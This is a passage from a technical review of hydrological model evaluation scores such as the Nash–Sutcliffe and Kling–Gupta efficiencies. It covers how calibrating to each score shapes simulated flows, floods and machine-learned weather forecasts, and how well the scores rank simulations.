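The defence of α = r therefore seems right for a best estimate of tomorrow's flow. A reservoir operator should want the conditional mean if errors in either direction do about equal harm and large errors do much more harm than small ones. Gupta and colleagues largely accept this for forecasts under normal conditions. But if the dam is nearly full and an underestimate would do far more harm than an overestimate, a high quantile, such as the flow with only a 10% chance of being exceeded, would be more useful. Squared error is the wrong score for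 a quantile forecast.

The defence has limits even for ordinary forecasts. A conditional mean has α = r, but so can other simulations. For example, a model could reach this ratio because its soil drains too slowly, and its flows might then be too low after every storm and too high in every dry spell. Also, not everything a model misses is unforeseeable, and some of the lost variability may come from faults that a better model would not have.

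Averaging the NSE over many records, as modellers do when they train one model on many rivers, can also favour a forecast other than the ordinary mean. Tyralis and Papacharalampous prove that the forecast with the best expected NSE is a weighted mean, in which each possible record counts in inverse proportion to its variance. Suppose next year is equally likely to be quiet or stormy, and the flow on a certain day will be 5 m³/s if the year is quiet and 15 m³/s if it is stormy. The ordinary mean is 10 m³/s. If the stormy year has four times the variance, the quiet year gets four times the weight, and the best forecast for the NSE is 7 m³/s. The difference vanishes for long series under conditions that keep the variance similar across possible records, so it matters most for short records.

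An engineer who estimates the once-in-a-century flood from a long simulated record needs the simulated floods to be as large and as frequent as real ones. A series of conditional means will understate them, however good the model is, because it leaves out the part of each flood that the model could not predict. In *On the deterministic and stochastic use of hydrologic models*, Farmer and Vogel (2016) demonstrated this bias with a simple linear model and a detailed rainfall-runoff model. They found that adding the errors back at random improved the distribution of the simulated flows. *Stochastic watershed model ensembles for long-range planning* also attributes a systematic bias in extreme events to omitting these errors, and uses added errors to turn one simulation into many possible ones.

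If a simulation is a conditional mean with an NSE of r², adding independent errors of the right size corrects its spread but lowers its expected NSE to 2r² − 1, because the simulated flow then differs from the real flow by two sets of errors instead of one. The averaged forecast would fall from 0.60 to 0.20. Stretching it to the right spread would lower its NSE only to 0.55, but would exaggerate the part of the flow that the model can predict to make up for the part it can't.

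The disagreement is therefore mainly about what simulations are for. Hydrologists often calibrate a model once and then use it both to forecast flows and to study floods. No single value of α suits both purposes.

### The NSE as a signal-to-noise measure

Duc and Sawada (2023), in *A signal-processing-based interpretation of the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency*, thought that the three-term formula obscured what the NSE measures, and looked for a single meaning. They treat the observed flow as a signal and the simulation as a noisy copy of it:

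s = o + b + ε

Here b is a constant offset and ε is random noise with standard deviation σe and no correlation with the observed flow. The MSE is then b² + σe², and

NSE = 1 − (b² + σe²)/σo²

The fraction is the strength of the noise relative to the variation in the signal. The two are equally strong when the NSE is zero, so zero has a meaning that does not depend on the observed mean as a baseline. Duc and Sawada advise against using the NSE to compare different flow regimes because the same noise gives a higher score where the signal varies more.

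The NSE is zero if the offset b equals σo and there is no random noise, and also if there is no offset and σe equals σo. A modeller can correct the first simulation, but not the second, by subtracting a constant. Duc and Sawada recognise that counting the offset as noise hides this important difference, so they define a version of the score without b², which gives 1 to the first simulation and 0 to the second.

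The larger difficulty is the assumption that the noise is uncorrelated with the observed flow. Such noise can only add variance, so the simulated flow must vary more than the observed flow, with α = 1/r. A simulation with this type of error needs a correlation of 0.71 to reach an NSE of zero, compared with 0.5 for one with the correct spread. Duc and Sawada present 0.7 as a general threshold for a good simulation, but under the ordinary NSE it applies only to this type of error. The assumption excludes the damped simulations that calibration tends to produce.

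Duc and Sawada illustrate the problem with a simulation whose noise is as strong as its signal, so its NSE is zero. They then halve all its values, taking the mean flow as zero for simplicity. Signal and noise shrink equally, but the NSE rises to 0.5. They see this as a contradiction, because halving a series adds no information about the river. The correlation r stays at 0.71, while α falls from 1.41 to 0.71, the value that gives the highest NSE for that r. The halved simulation is a better estimate of the flow because its mean squared error is half as large, so the result is a contradiction only if the NSE is supposed to measure noise alone.

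Their solution is a generalised NSE that divides the noise by the signal as it appears in the simulation, after any shrinking or stretching. With offsets removed it becomes

generalised NSE = 2 − 1/r²

which gives 1 to both the too-wet and the damped forecast, 0.44 to the misordered one and 0.33 to the averaged one. This is a useful separation of repairable from unrepairable forecasts, but it depends only on the correlation and so ranks them just as r² does. A simulation with a tenth of the river's variability could get a perfect score, and Duc and Sawada accordingly advise reporting the scaling factor as well. The observed mean, which has an NSE of zero, becomes the worst possible simulation because it has no information about the river's rises and falls. The search for one meaning thus ends with two numbers, because noise and scale are different errors.

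### What means and variances leave out

Even together, r, α and βn do not fully describe a simulation. They use only means, variances and a covariance, which fully describe a pair of series if the values follow a joint normal distribution. River flows are usually far from normal, with many low values and a few very high ones, so two simulations can have the same three components even if one misses the highest floods and the other spreads its errors over ordinary days.

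Koutsoyiannis accepts the NSE as the best single measure of a model and considers the Kling-Gupta efficiency a rather arbitrary combination, but argues that both fail when the data are far from normally distributed. In a synthetic example, 1,000 "observed" values have frequent tall peaks that a smooth simulation misses. The correlation is 0.36 and the NSE is 0.02, so the simulation looks useless. Taking logarithms of both series raises the correlation to 0.57 and the NSE to 0.28. The simulation follows the general rise and fall of the series reasonably well, but errors at the peaks outweighed this agreement in the original score.

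Logarithms have no value at zero flow, and Koutsoyiannis had to leave out 24% of the points for that reason. A modified transformation avoids the problem:

x* = λ ln(1 + x/λ)

It leaves values much smaller than λ almost unchanged and compresses large ones roughly like a logarithm. With λ = 1, an error of 10 at a flow of 100 counts about as much as an error of 0.1 at a flow of 0.1. With λ chosen to suit the example, the NSE rises to 0.48.

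The 0.48 and the 0.02 measure different things, so the higher score is not the true quality that the lower one concealed. Someone building a flood wall needs the flow in cubic metres per second. Koutsoyiannis agrees that the original score matters, and argues only that a model which does well after transformation is not worthless. A transformation also changes the best forecast. For flows whose logarithms are normally distributed, minimising the squared error of the logarithms leads to the median flow, which is below the mean, so a model fitted this way tends to underestimate the total volume of water.

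For the extremes themselves, Koutsoyiannis proposes measures based on "knowable moments", or K-moments. The upper K-moment of order p is the expected value of the largest of p independent values, and the lower one is the expected value of the smallest. Half the distance between them, Dp, measures spread, and increasing p shifts the emphasis towards the extremes. The corresponding score compares the spread of the errors with that of the observations:

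1 − Dp(errors)/Dp(observations)

In the synthetic example, the score gets worse as p increases because the simulation is poorest at the peaks. A modeller can see this by plotting the score against p, whereas the NSE gives one value for all flows. Bias needs a separate measure because adding a constant to every error does not change the spread of the errors.

K-moments do not depend on the order of the values, so they cannot show whether a model does more than reproduce the seasonal cycle. To check this, Koutsoyiannis recommends subtracting each month's mean and dividing by its standard deviation before scoring. In earlier work by Koutsoyiannis and colleagues, some models had an NSE as high as 0.85 on the original series but a negative NSE after this adjustment.

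## Calibration experiments: what models become when fitted to the score

The NSE is highest when α equals r, and it gives volume errors little weight on flashy rivers. A model calibrated to it should therefore simulate flows that vary too little, and may get their total volume wrong. The size of these errors depends on what the model's equations allow. Hydrologists can measure the effect by calibrating the same model twice, once to the NSE and once to another score. Gupta and colleagues did this in 2009, using a score they devised, the Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE), for the second calibration.

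### The Kling-Gupta efficiency

The KGE treats r, α and β as three coordinates. A perfect simulation lies at (1, 1, 1), and the KGE is one minus the straight-line distance from that point:

KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²]

The KGE uses the bias ratio β instead of βn, so a 10% error in volume adds the same amount to the squared distance on every river. In the five-day example, the correlation, spread and bias terms differ from 1 by 0.051, 0.368 and 0.167, which gives a KGE of 0.593. Spread accounts for 82% of the squared distance and correlation for less than 2%. In the additive split of the MSE, spread accounts for 42% of the same simulation's error and correlation for 20%.

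A modeller who tries many parameter sets will reach a limit where improving one of r, α and β worsens another. The parameter sets at that limit form a Pareto front, and the one whose values of r, α and β are closest to (1, 1, 1) has the highest KGE. Gupta and colleagues plotted such a front for the Glan River in Austria. They also gave a version of the KGE with a separate weight for each statistic, but kept the weights equal in their experiment.

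The KGE separates the four forecasts that all had an NSE of 0.60:

| Forecast | NSE | KGE |
|---|---|---|
| Misordered | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Too wet | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Averaged | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Damped | 0.60 | 0.37 |

This ranking would suit some users and mislead others. The misordered forecast ranks first even though it gives the wrong flow on four days out of five, while the damped forecast, which would be perfect if its swings were scaled up, ranks last.

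Gupta and colleagues claimed less for the KGE than its later popularity suggests. They used it to illustrate that fitting a model by squared error causes systematic problems, and wrote that their main purpose was "not to design an improved measure of model performance". They thought many other combinations would also have been sensible.

They also pointed out what was probably the KGE's worst feature, that both regression slopes equal r at α = 1. With a correlation of 0.8, when the river is 10 m³/s above its mean, the simulation is on average 8 m³/s above its own. This is still an underestimate, though a smaller one than at the NSE's optimum, where the simulation is only 6.4 m³/s above. When the simulation is 10 m³/s above its mean, the river is also 10 m³/s above on average at the NSE's optimum, but only 8 m³/s above at the KGE's. A forecaster who takes the KGE-fitted model's high flows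 at face value will therefore expect too much water.

### Forty-nine Austrian basins

The experiment covered 49 lowland and pre-alpine basins of 113 to 689 km², none of them dominated by snowmelt. The share of precipitation that reached the river ranged from 9% in dry basins to 72% in wet ones. The model resembled HBV, a Swedish rainfall-runoff model that passes rain and melted snow through a few connected stores. Gupta and colleagues fitted six parameters, including how much water the soil can hold and how fast each store drains, to five years of daily flows in each basin. They used a search that ran the model about 2,000 times, then tested the result on the next three years.

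| | Fitted to the NSE | Fitted to the KGE |
|---|---|---|
| Basins with α within 10% of 1, calibration | 18% | 100% |
| Basins with a volume error above 10%, calibration | 16% | none |
| Median of the fitted score, calibration | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Median of the fitted score, evaluation | 0.59 | 0.72 |

As the algebra predicts, α was close to r in most of the NSE fits and was near 1 in only one basin. The correlations were almost the same whichever score the model was fitted to.

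The first two rows of the table are unsurprising, because the KGE contains α and β and a search that maximises it will naturally bring them close to 1. An experiment like this also cannot show which score is better, since each set of parameters tends to do best on the score used to fit it. The useful finding is that even a simple model could match the spread and volume of the river's flow with hardly any loss of correlation and only a slightly lower NSE. The damped flows therefore came from the choice of score rather than the model's structure.

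The results were more mixed in the evaluation years. The NSE fell by a similar amount for both sets of parameters. The median α of the KGE fits stayed near 1, though individual basins scattered more widely around it, while the NSE fits still varied too little. The KGE fits mostly lost their advantage in volume, with the NSE fits only slightly worse. The two periods were short, at five and three years, and the evaluation years had about 5% less precipitation. Gupta and colleagues also did not account for uncertainty in the parameters or the statistics, so small differences between the two fits mean little.

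After calibration, correlation accounted for most of the remaining error in all 49 basins, under either score. But when Gupta and colleagues ran the Glan River model with random, uncalibrated parameters, the error came mainly from volume in some of the poorer runs and mainly from spread in others. A small volume share in a calibrated model may therefore mean only that calibration has already removed most of the volume error. Correlation is likely to be the largest fault in a well-calibrated model, so splitting the score to find this adds rather little information.

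In 14 of the 49 basins, none of the six parameters differed between the two fits by more than 10% of its permitted range. Fitting to the KGE instead of the NSE typically made the surface and groundwater stores drain faster and sent more water over the surface, so the river rose higher and fell more quickly. Fitting to the NSE had damped the flow by making the catchment drain more slowly. The fitted drainage time therefore depends partly on the choice of score, not only on the catchment.

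This sensitivity matters for rivers without gauges, where modellers must borrow parameters from elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues warn that even a small error in one parameter could distort the variability or volume of the simulated flow.

### The Zaya River, split both ways

On the Zaya River, fitting to the KGE improved r, α and β and raised the KGE from 0.685 to 0.732, but it lowered the NSE. The pattern was the same but weaker in the Pitten and Glan basins, where r rose by at most 0.003 and the NSE fell by about 0.01.

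Murphy's split and the additive split both account for the lost skill on the Zaya, but they blame different things:

| Part of 1 − NSE | Fitted to the NSE | Fitted to the KGE |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy: correlation, 1 − r² | 0.490 | 0.463 |
| Murphy: conditional bias, (r − α)² | 0.025 | 0.086 |
| Additive: correlation, 2α(1 − r) | 0.498 | 0.548 |
| Additive: spread, (1 − α)² | 0.017 | 0.001 |

In Murphy's split, the KGE fit looks like a better model whose output varies too much for forecasting. In the additive split, the spread error almost vanishes, but the correlation error grows even though the correlation has improved, because that error is multiplied by α, which has risen. A modeller who saw only the additive figures might look for a timing fault that the new parameters had reduced.

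Murphy's version also shows that shrinking the KGE fit's departures from the mean by 29% would bring α down to r and raise the NSE to about 0.537. The NSE fit scores 0.484 and could reach only about 0.510 with the same kind of correction. With hindsight, calibrating to the KGE and then shrinking the output would have given a higher NSE for this river and these five years than calibrating to the NSE.

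A model that can scale its output freely behaves differently, as *Kling-Gupta linear regression* proves for linear regression. Ordinary least squares gives the highest NSE. The fit with the highest KGE has the same slopes multiplied by 1/r, with the intercept adjusted to keep the mean right. Both fits have the same correlation with the observations, and no choice of coefficients maximises both scores:

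| | Least squares | Fitted to the KGE |
|---|---|---|
| α | r | 1 |
| NSE | r² | 2r − 1 |
| KGE | 1 − √2(1 − r) | r |

The loss in NSE is r² − (2r − 1), or (1 − r)². It is only 0.01 at a correlation of 0.9, but 0.25 at a correlation of 0.5. This helps to explain why calibrating to the KGE seemed to lower the NSE so little in Austria, where most of the correlations were high.

In the linear case, the extra variation contains no new information about the river. The paper illustrates this with a million simulated values and a predictor whose correlation with them is 0.29. The observations have a variance of 4.36, and the least-squares predictions have a variance of 0.36. The KGE fit raises the predictions' variance to 4.36 by making them respond far more strongly to the same weak predictor. By the formulas above, the NSE drops from 0.08 to −0.42.

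In the extreme case, where the predictor has no correlation with the observed flow, a least-squares fit predicts the mean every time. The KGE fit still produces swings as large as the observed ones, and its score is the same whether the slope is positive or negative. An α of 1 is therefore poor evidence that a model explains a river's variability. The Zaya model gained some correlation, but only because a rainfall-runoff model cannot change its spread without also changing the shape of its floods.

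### Annual floods in 492 American basins

A fairer comparison needs a measure that is not part of either score. Mizukami, Rakovec and colleagues (2019), in *On the choice of calibration metrics for “high-flow” estimation using hydrologic models*, used the largest flow of each year, which engineers need to estimate flood risk. They calibrated two models, VIC and mHM, separately in 492 basins across the contiguous United States, using data from 1999 to 2008, and evaluated them on data from 1989 to 1999.

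Each model was fitted to five scores: the NSE, the ordinary KGE, two versions of the KGE that multiplied the error in α by 2 or by 5, and the percentage error in the average annual peak. The last score directly measured what the study was about.

Calibrating to the NSE produced the worst annual peaks of the five scores, although many hydrologists expect it to be good for floods because squaring gives large errors so much weight. Changing to the KGE improved the median error in the peaks by about 5% for VIC and 10% for mHM in the evaluation period, and the peaks improved at least slightly in more than 85% of the basins. The change also lowered the NSE by 3% to 10%. These results support the algebra, which shows that a score can be very sensitive to errors during floods and still favour a simulation whose floods are too small.

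Models calibrated to the KGE still tended to underestimate the variability of flow, with a median α in the evaluation period of 0.94 for mHM and 0.83 for VIC. Multiplying the error in α by 5 brought VIC's variability closer to that observed, but its mean flow became too high and its correlation fell. VIC also did worse than mHM under every score, so part of its shortfall came from the model or its choice of free parameters, and changing the score would not fix it.

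Fitting directly to the annual peaks reproduced those peaks best but made the rest of the simulation worse. Correlation fell, and errors in spread and volume varied more from basin to basin. Even the total volume of the highest fifth of daily flows was simulated no better than under the other scores, and for VIC it was simulated worse. The improvement in peaks also carried over less well to the evaluation years.

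*Signatures-and-sensitivity-based multi-criteria variational calibration for distributed hydrological modeling applied to Mediterranean floods* (2023) found the same problem in a more extreme form. It also reports that fitting to the KGE gives better peaks than fitting to the NSE. Adding features of individual floods to the fit then cut the relative error in peak flow by a factor of 15 to 18 for the floods used in calibration, but by only 1.4 to 1.7 in a later period. The ordinary scores got worse by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6.

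Mizukami and colleagues also estimated the flood that a river exceeds once in 5, 10 or 20 years. The typical estimate was too low for both models under all five scores, and the shortfall grew with the rarity of the flood. When they fitted mHM directly to the annual peaks, the median error in the average peak was under 5%, but the 20-year flood was still almost 20% too low. A model can match the average peak and still underestimate rare floods, because their size depends more on how much the peaks vary from year to year.

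Adding random errors back to the simulated flows, as Farmer and Vogel had done, improved the spread and the annual peaks regardless of the score used for calibration. It lowered the correlation because the added errors were independent from day to day. Mizukami and colleagues still prefer a model that produces the floods without added errors. That seems right for predicting what a storm will do, but it matters less to a designer who needs only the frequency of large flows.

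### A weather model trained on squared error

Rainfall-runoff models have few parameters and can damp their output only in certain ways. A large neural network has much more freedom, which makes it a stricter test of the α = r result. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, studied GraphCast, a machine-learned model that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. Its developers trained it to minimise the mean squared error, and its forecasts are too smooth, with storms a few days ahead in roughly the right place but too weak.

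Subich and colleagues split each weather map into waves of different lengths. At each wavelength, the ratio of simulated to observed amplitude corresponds to α, and coherence, which measures how well the forecast waves line up with the real ones, corresponds to r. Squared error is smallest when the two are equal, so a network should damp each wavelength to the extent that it cannot predict it. Short waves are the least predictable, especially several days ahead, so they should lose the most amplitude.

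The training record of a coarser version of GraphCast shows this happening. For temperature waves about 400 km long, the amplitude fell quickly at the start of training, then partly recovered as the network learned to predict them. After the first adjustment, amplitude and coherence stayed close together, so α = r roughly held for the rest of training. In river models, this can only be checked at the end of calibration.

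Their remedy starts from the additive split. At one wavelength, as a fraction of the observed variance, the squared error is

(1 − α)² + 2α(1 − r)

The α in the last term lets a network reduce its error by flattening the forecast. Subich and colleagues replaced that α with the larger of 1 and α²:

(1 − α)² + 2 max(1, α²)(1 − r)

At a coherence of 0.8, damping the waves from full amplitude to α = 0.8 lowers the ordinary error from 0.40 to 0.36 but raises the adjusted error from 0.40 to 0.44. The network can therefore reduce the adjusted error only by getting the amplitude right or by predicting the waves better.

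They then trained the existing GraphCast further with the new error measure and tested it on the weather of 2022. The extra training ran on four to eight graphics processors at a time and took about 26 processor-days in total. By their measure, the finest detail that a five-day forecast could represent went from 1,250 km to 160 km. The improvement is large on any reading, but calling it eightfold would be too simple because the two figures are defined differently. The 1,250 km is the wavelength at which the original model had lost a quarter of the real variance. The retrained model never smoothed in that way, so the 160 km marks the point at which it began to produce too much variance in long forecasts.

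Tropical cyclones provided a test separate from the error measure. The original model made the storms too weak, increasingly so at longer range. The retrained model kept them about as strong as they were in the weather analyses used to start the forecasts, although the storms in those analyses were a little weaker than observed. The two models had equivalent errors in storm position. Both placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km five days ahead, but the original made it unrealistically weak.

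As a control, Subich and colleagues gave GraphCast the same additional training with ordinary squared error. Its forecasts stayed smooth, so the sharpness came from the new error measure. Some of the other gains came partly from the extra training. The team also scored groups of nine forecasts started 12 hours apart, using a measure on which lower is better. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface five days ahead, a standard test of large-scale weather, the original model scored 84.3, the control 82.1 and the adjusted model 80.5, so extra training alone produced more than half of that improvement.

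The method did less well for precipitation, where forecasts got worse at short range and only slightly better at long range. Subich and colleagues attribute this to rainfall being often local and never negative, so its waves do not vary in the roughly normal way the method assumes. River flow also cannot be negative and comes in bursts, so a river version of the correction would need its own test.

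### What the KGE costs

The KGE replaces the NSE's awkward weighting with one that is easy to see but just as arbitrary. It penalises a correlation of 0.9 as much as a 10% error in volume or a 10% error in spread. There is no hydrological reason to treat these as equally bad, and they plainly differ in importance for a reservoir and a flood warning service.

The difference in weighting can be dramatic. Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019), in *Inherent benchmark or not?*, took three observed flow records and added a constant to every day, so that correlation and spread were perfect and only the volume was wrong:

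| σo/μo of the river | Volume error | NSE | KGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 39% | −0.95 | 0.61 |
| 2.06 | 40% | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 5.00 | 97% | 0.96 | 0.03 |

The first two simulations get similar KGE scores because their volume errors are similar, but by the NSE one is excellent and the other is worse than useless. On the third river, the simulation has almost twice the right amount of water and still gets an NSE of 0.96. However, its flood peaks are nearly perfect because the constant is tiny compared with them, so a modeller who rejected it for a KGE of 0.03 might be discarding a good flood model.

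Changing the weights can help, but it makes the value of the score harder to interpret. Knoben and colleagues report that giving spread five times the weight of the other statistics raises the third river's KGE from 0.03 to 0.81. Multiplying the spread error by 5 in the weighted formula of Gupta and colleagues would leave the score at 0.03, because that error is already zero. Dividing the errors in correlation and volume by 5 instead gives 0.81. Both methods use the same relative weights and rank simulations in the same order, but their scores are very different.

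The KGE also lacks the NSE's natural zero. A constant forecast of the observed mean has β = 1 and α = 0. Its correlation is undefined, since it never varies, but 0 is the sensible value to use. Then

KGE = 1 − √(1 + 1 + 0) = 1 − √2 ≈ −0.41

Knoben and colleagues list several studies that used a KGE of 0 as the threshold between good and bad models, apparently by analogy with the NSE. Those studies would have classed a model with a KGE of −0.2 as bad, even though it has a higher KGE than the observed mean.

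A river's own record in random order scores well above the observed mean on the KGE but well below it on the NSE. Its KGE is about 0, because only its correlation is wrong, while its NSE is about −1. The series is useless to a forecaster, so for forecasting the NSE ranking is surely right. Someone who needs a realistic range of flows and does not care about dates could defend the KGE ranking.

Dividing the squared distance by 2 before taking the root gives a prediction of the observed mean a score of 0 and keeps a perfect score at 1. The five-day example then scores 0.71 instead of 0.59. Knoben and colleagues point out that this rescaling has a drawback too. When correlation and spread are perfect, an ordinary KGE of 0.95 means a 5% error in volume, but a rescaled score of 0.95 does not.

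Readers also need to know which version of the KGE a paper uses. *RiverFormer* uses a 2012 version that replaces α with α/β, the ratio of the two series' coefficients of variation. In the five-day example, that ratio is 0.542, and switching to this version lowers the KGE from 0.593 to 0.510 for the same simulation.

The KGE and the NSE share the weakness of describing a whole record by a single mean, although a river may have very different flows in March and September. To address this, Jawad, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric*, divide the record into consecutive sections, typically of 30 days, and give each section its own mean. The volume term becomes the average squared percentage error in the section means. The terms for spread and correlation use each day's departure from its section's mean.

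They tested this on 15 American catchments, mainly with a model that has five stores and 111 trainable parameters. Models trained on the rescaled KGE tended to underestimate low flows. With 30-day sections, the simulated flow duration curve followed the observed one closely in nearly every catchment, while high flows were simulated about as well as before, or slightly worse in a few catchments. This is probably largely because a 20% error in a dry month now counts as much as a 20% error in a wet one. But models trained with one-day sections underestimated the highest flows, and very short sections made the score unstable in arid catchments.

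The evidence for the new score is weaker than one would expect from the number of catchments. Jawad and colleagues trained each model from ten random starting points and kept the one with the best average result over the training and evaluation years combined, so the evaluation data influenced the choice of model. The flow duration curves also cover all 20 years, including the 12 used for training. They chose the section length of 30 days after looking at results from the same 15 catchments. A test on other rivers, with the section length fixed beforehand, would be more convincing.

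## Ranking tests: does the score pick the better simulation?

A model fitted to one score usually does best on that score, so a fairer test is to take two finished simulations, establish by some other means which is better, and check whether that one gets the higher score. Hydrologists have done this by constructing pairs in which one simulation is better by design, and by asking experts to judge graphs of real simulations.

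### Two floods with a known answer

Cinkus, Mazzilli and colleagues (2023), in *When best is the enemy of good*, invented a record of two identical floods, one after the other, and made simulations of it by multiplying the flows in each flood by its own constant. They used 361 constants from 0.44 to 2.29, spaced so that underestimates and overestimates were equally common. Pairing every constant for the first flood with every constant for the second gave 130,321 simulations, all with the correct flood timing.

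They scored each simulation with nine measures: the NSE, the KGE, six variants of the KGE, and the modified index of agreement, d1. The last of these uses absolute errors instead of squared ones:

d1 = 1 − Σ|s − o| / Σ(|s − μo| + |o − μo|)

In the main example, both simulations underestimate the first flood by 25%. One matches the second flood exactly, while the other overestimates it by 20%.

| | Second flood exact | Second flood 20% too large |
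|---|---|---|
| Factors for the two floods | 0.75 and 1 | 0.75 and 1.2 |
| Bias ratio, β | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Variability ratio, α | 0.89 | 1.01 |
| Correlation, r | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The simulation with the exact second flood is at least as close to the observed flow as the other simulation on every day of the record. Yet the KGE and all six variants give it a lower score. Calculated from the components in the table, the KGE is about 0.84 for the better simulation and 0.95 for the worse one.

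This happens because the surplus in the second flood offsets the shortage in the first. The bias ratio β is the average of the two factors, so changing the second factor from 1 to 1.2 raises β from 0.875 to 0.975. The larger second peak also replaces the variability lost in the first flood, which improves α. Only correlation gets worse, and it falls by just 0.03 on the rounded figures.

The example is typical of the whole set. Whenever the first flood was wrong, the KGE and its variants gave their highest score to a simulation in which the second flood was wrong in the opposite direction. The most extreme case was the Liu mean efficiency, a variant meant to improve the simulation of extreme events:

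LME = 1 − √[(rα − 1)² + (β − 1)²]

When a simulation multiplies each of two identical floods by its own factor, rα and β both equal the average of the two factors. A simulation that halves the first flood and makes the second 50% too large therefore gets a perfect score of 1.

### Where the cancelled error goes

The NSE and d1 gave the highest score to the simulation with the exact second flood every time. For the NSE this follows from the formula. Multiplying a flood by a factor ω makes the error on each day (ω − 1) times the observed flow. If S is the sum of the squared flows in one flood, and F0² is again the sum of squares about the observed mean,

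1 − NSE = [(ω1 − 1)² + (ω2 − 1)²] × S/F0²

Neither square can be negative, so an error in the second flood can only add to the error from the first. In the main example, the bracket grows from 0.0625 to 0.1025, so the loss of skill is 64% larger.

Errors can still cancel inside the NSE's bias and variability terms, but the correlation term then grows by more than the others shrink. Murphy's split shows this for the main example. (The figures use a mean flow of 0.64 standard deviations, which the published bias values imply.)

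| Part of 1 − NSE | Second flood exact | Second flood 20% too large |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, 1 − r² | 0.028 | 0.070 |
| Conditional bias, (r − α)² | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Unconditional bias, βn² | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Total | 0.044 | 0.072 |

The two bias terms together fall by 0.014, while the loss from correlation rises by 0.042. The KGE also has a correlation term, but it squares the difference between r and 1. Before rounding, that difference grows from 0.014 to 0.036, but its square remains much smaller than the drop in squared volume error, which falls from 0.016 to almost zero. In the NSE, the loss from correlation is 1 − r², which is close to 2(1 − r) when r is near 1, so a small drop in correlation counts for much more.

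The result supports the NSE less than it appears to, because none of the simulations had timing errors and so the NSE's known fault had little chance to affect the ranking. If the second flood had arrived a day late, reducing its size could have raised the NSE, even though the peak would then have been too small as well as late.

The better simulation is also not better for every purpose. For a reservoir large enough to store both floods, the total volume matters more than the flow on any one day. The simulation with the exact second flood gives 12.5% too little water, and the other only 2.5% too little, so a reservoir manager could reasonably accept the KGE's ranking. But the second total is close only because the errors in the two floods happen to offset each other. If next year brings two floods of the first kind, the volume will be 25% too low.

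### A spring in Slovenia

Cancelling errors also affect real models. Cinkus and colleagues compared two simulations of the Unica springs in Slovenia, which drain about 820 km² of limestone. One came from a convolutional neural network, which learns patterns from sequences of weather data, and the other from a bucket model, which passes water through a few connected stores. They tested both against one year of observed flow not used to calibrate either model.

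| | Neural network | Bucket model |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, r | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Variability ratio, α | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| Bias ratio, β | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| NSE | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| KGE | 0.76 | 0.87 |

(The last two rows follow from the published components.) The bucket model gets the total volume exactly right and is closer to the right spread, but it greatly overestimates the February and September floods and misses two smaller ones. Its absolute errors over the year total 16% more than the neural network's. The network's main faults are that it slightly underestimates the total volume and produces constant small oscillations when the flow is low.

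The neural network has a higher NSE than the bucket model mostly because its flows correlate better with the observations. In Murphy's split, imperfect correlation lowers the NSE by 0.098 for the neural network and 0.154 for the bucket model. The conditional bias is almost the same for both, at 0.029 for the neural network and 0.032 for the bucket model, so the neural network's damped flows alone do not explain its higher score.

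This case is weaker evidence than the synthetic one, where the better model is known by construction. Cinkus and colleagues judged the neural network better by looking at the graphs, which they acknowledge is subjective. They also deliberately chose a bucket simulation with noticeable cancelling errors. The example shows that cancelling errors can raise a realistic model's score, but not how often this happens.

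It does show that good component values don't prove a simulation is good. A β of 1 can mean that the flow is right every day, or that large errors in opposite directions cancel. An α of 1 can likewise come from one flood that is too large and another that is too small. Gupta and colleagues recommended looking at correlation, spread and volume separately, but here the bucket model is ahead on two of the three. Calculating the components for each flood would reveal more. In the synthetic example, β would be 0.75 for the first flood and 1.2 for the second, so the errors would no longer cancel.

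### Choosing another score or other weights

Cinkus and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to use a score that is less affected by cancelling errors. They recommend d1 and three of the KGE variants, and leave out the NSE because of its problems with variability.

One of the recommended variants is the 2012 version of the KGE, which replaces α with α/β. When the first flood is too small and the second is exact, the simulated volume and spread are too low by similar proportions, so α/β stays close to 1. Enlarging the second flood then does not improve the spread term, though it still improves β. The non-parametric KGE, another recommended variant, uses the correlation between the ranks of the flows instead of between the flows themselves. It was the only KGE variant to give the neural network the higher score at the Unica springs, where the rank correlation was 0.94 for the neural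 network and 0.83 for the bucket model.

The second remedy is to give correlation more weight in the KGE. At the Unica springs, the neural network scores higher than the bucket model once the weight on correlation reaches four times the weight on spread and volume. Because the formula multiplies each error by its weight before squaring, an error in correlation then counts sixteen times as much as an equal error in volume. With the 2012 version of the KGE, three times the weight is enough.

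Reweighting is a poor general fix. Cinkus and colleagues knew that a weight of 4 was enough only because they had already decided which model was better. The synthetic example needs a weight of about 5, and would need about 10 if both errors were half as large (factors of 0.875 and 1.1). As the errors shrink, the loss of correlation shrinks much faster than the errors in volume and spread, so the required weight keeps rising and no fixed weight can stop the KGE from rewarding cancellation between small errors.

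### Asking hydrologists to choose

Hydrologists have long checked simulations by eye, and many trust a graph more than a score. The largest study comparing the two is *In Defense of Metrics* (Martin Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023). Its 622 participants, recruited mostly through Twitter and email, made 14,586 comparisons on a public website. About two-thirds of them worked in academia.

Each comparison showed two years of observed flow on a river in the Great Lakes region and simulations from two unnamed models. Participants could choose either model as better or rate the two as equally good or equally bad. On the website, they were asked to focus on high flows in some comparisons, low flows in others, and the whole record in the rest. The simulations came from 13 models whose developers had not seen the observed flows for those years.

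Gauch and colleagues ranked the models by the percentage of comparisons they won, leaving out ties. When participants considered the whole record, the results were as follows:

| Models | Comparisons won | Median KGE |
|---|---|---|
| Five models calibrated by region | 22–36% | 0.45–0.62 |
| Seven models calibrated river by river | 49–68% | 0.74–0.79 |
| One neural network trained on all the rivers | 87% | 0.82 |

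The scores and the participants' choices rank the three groups in the same order. Gauch, Kratzert and one of their co-authors had built the winning neural network, but the model names were hidden, so bias towards it is unlikely. The agreement is much weaker among the seven models calibrated river by river. GR4J had the lowest median KGE of the seven but won 67% of its comparisons, while HYMOD2 had a slightly higher KGE and won only 53%. This suggests that the KGE is reliable for large differences between models but not for small ones.

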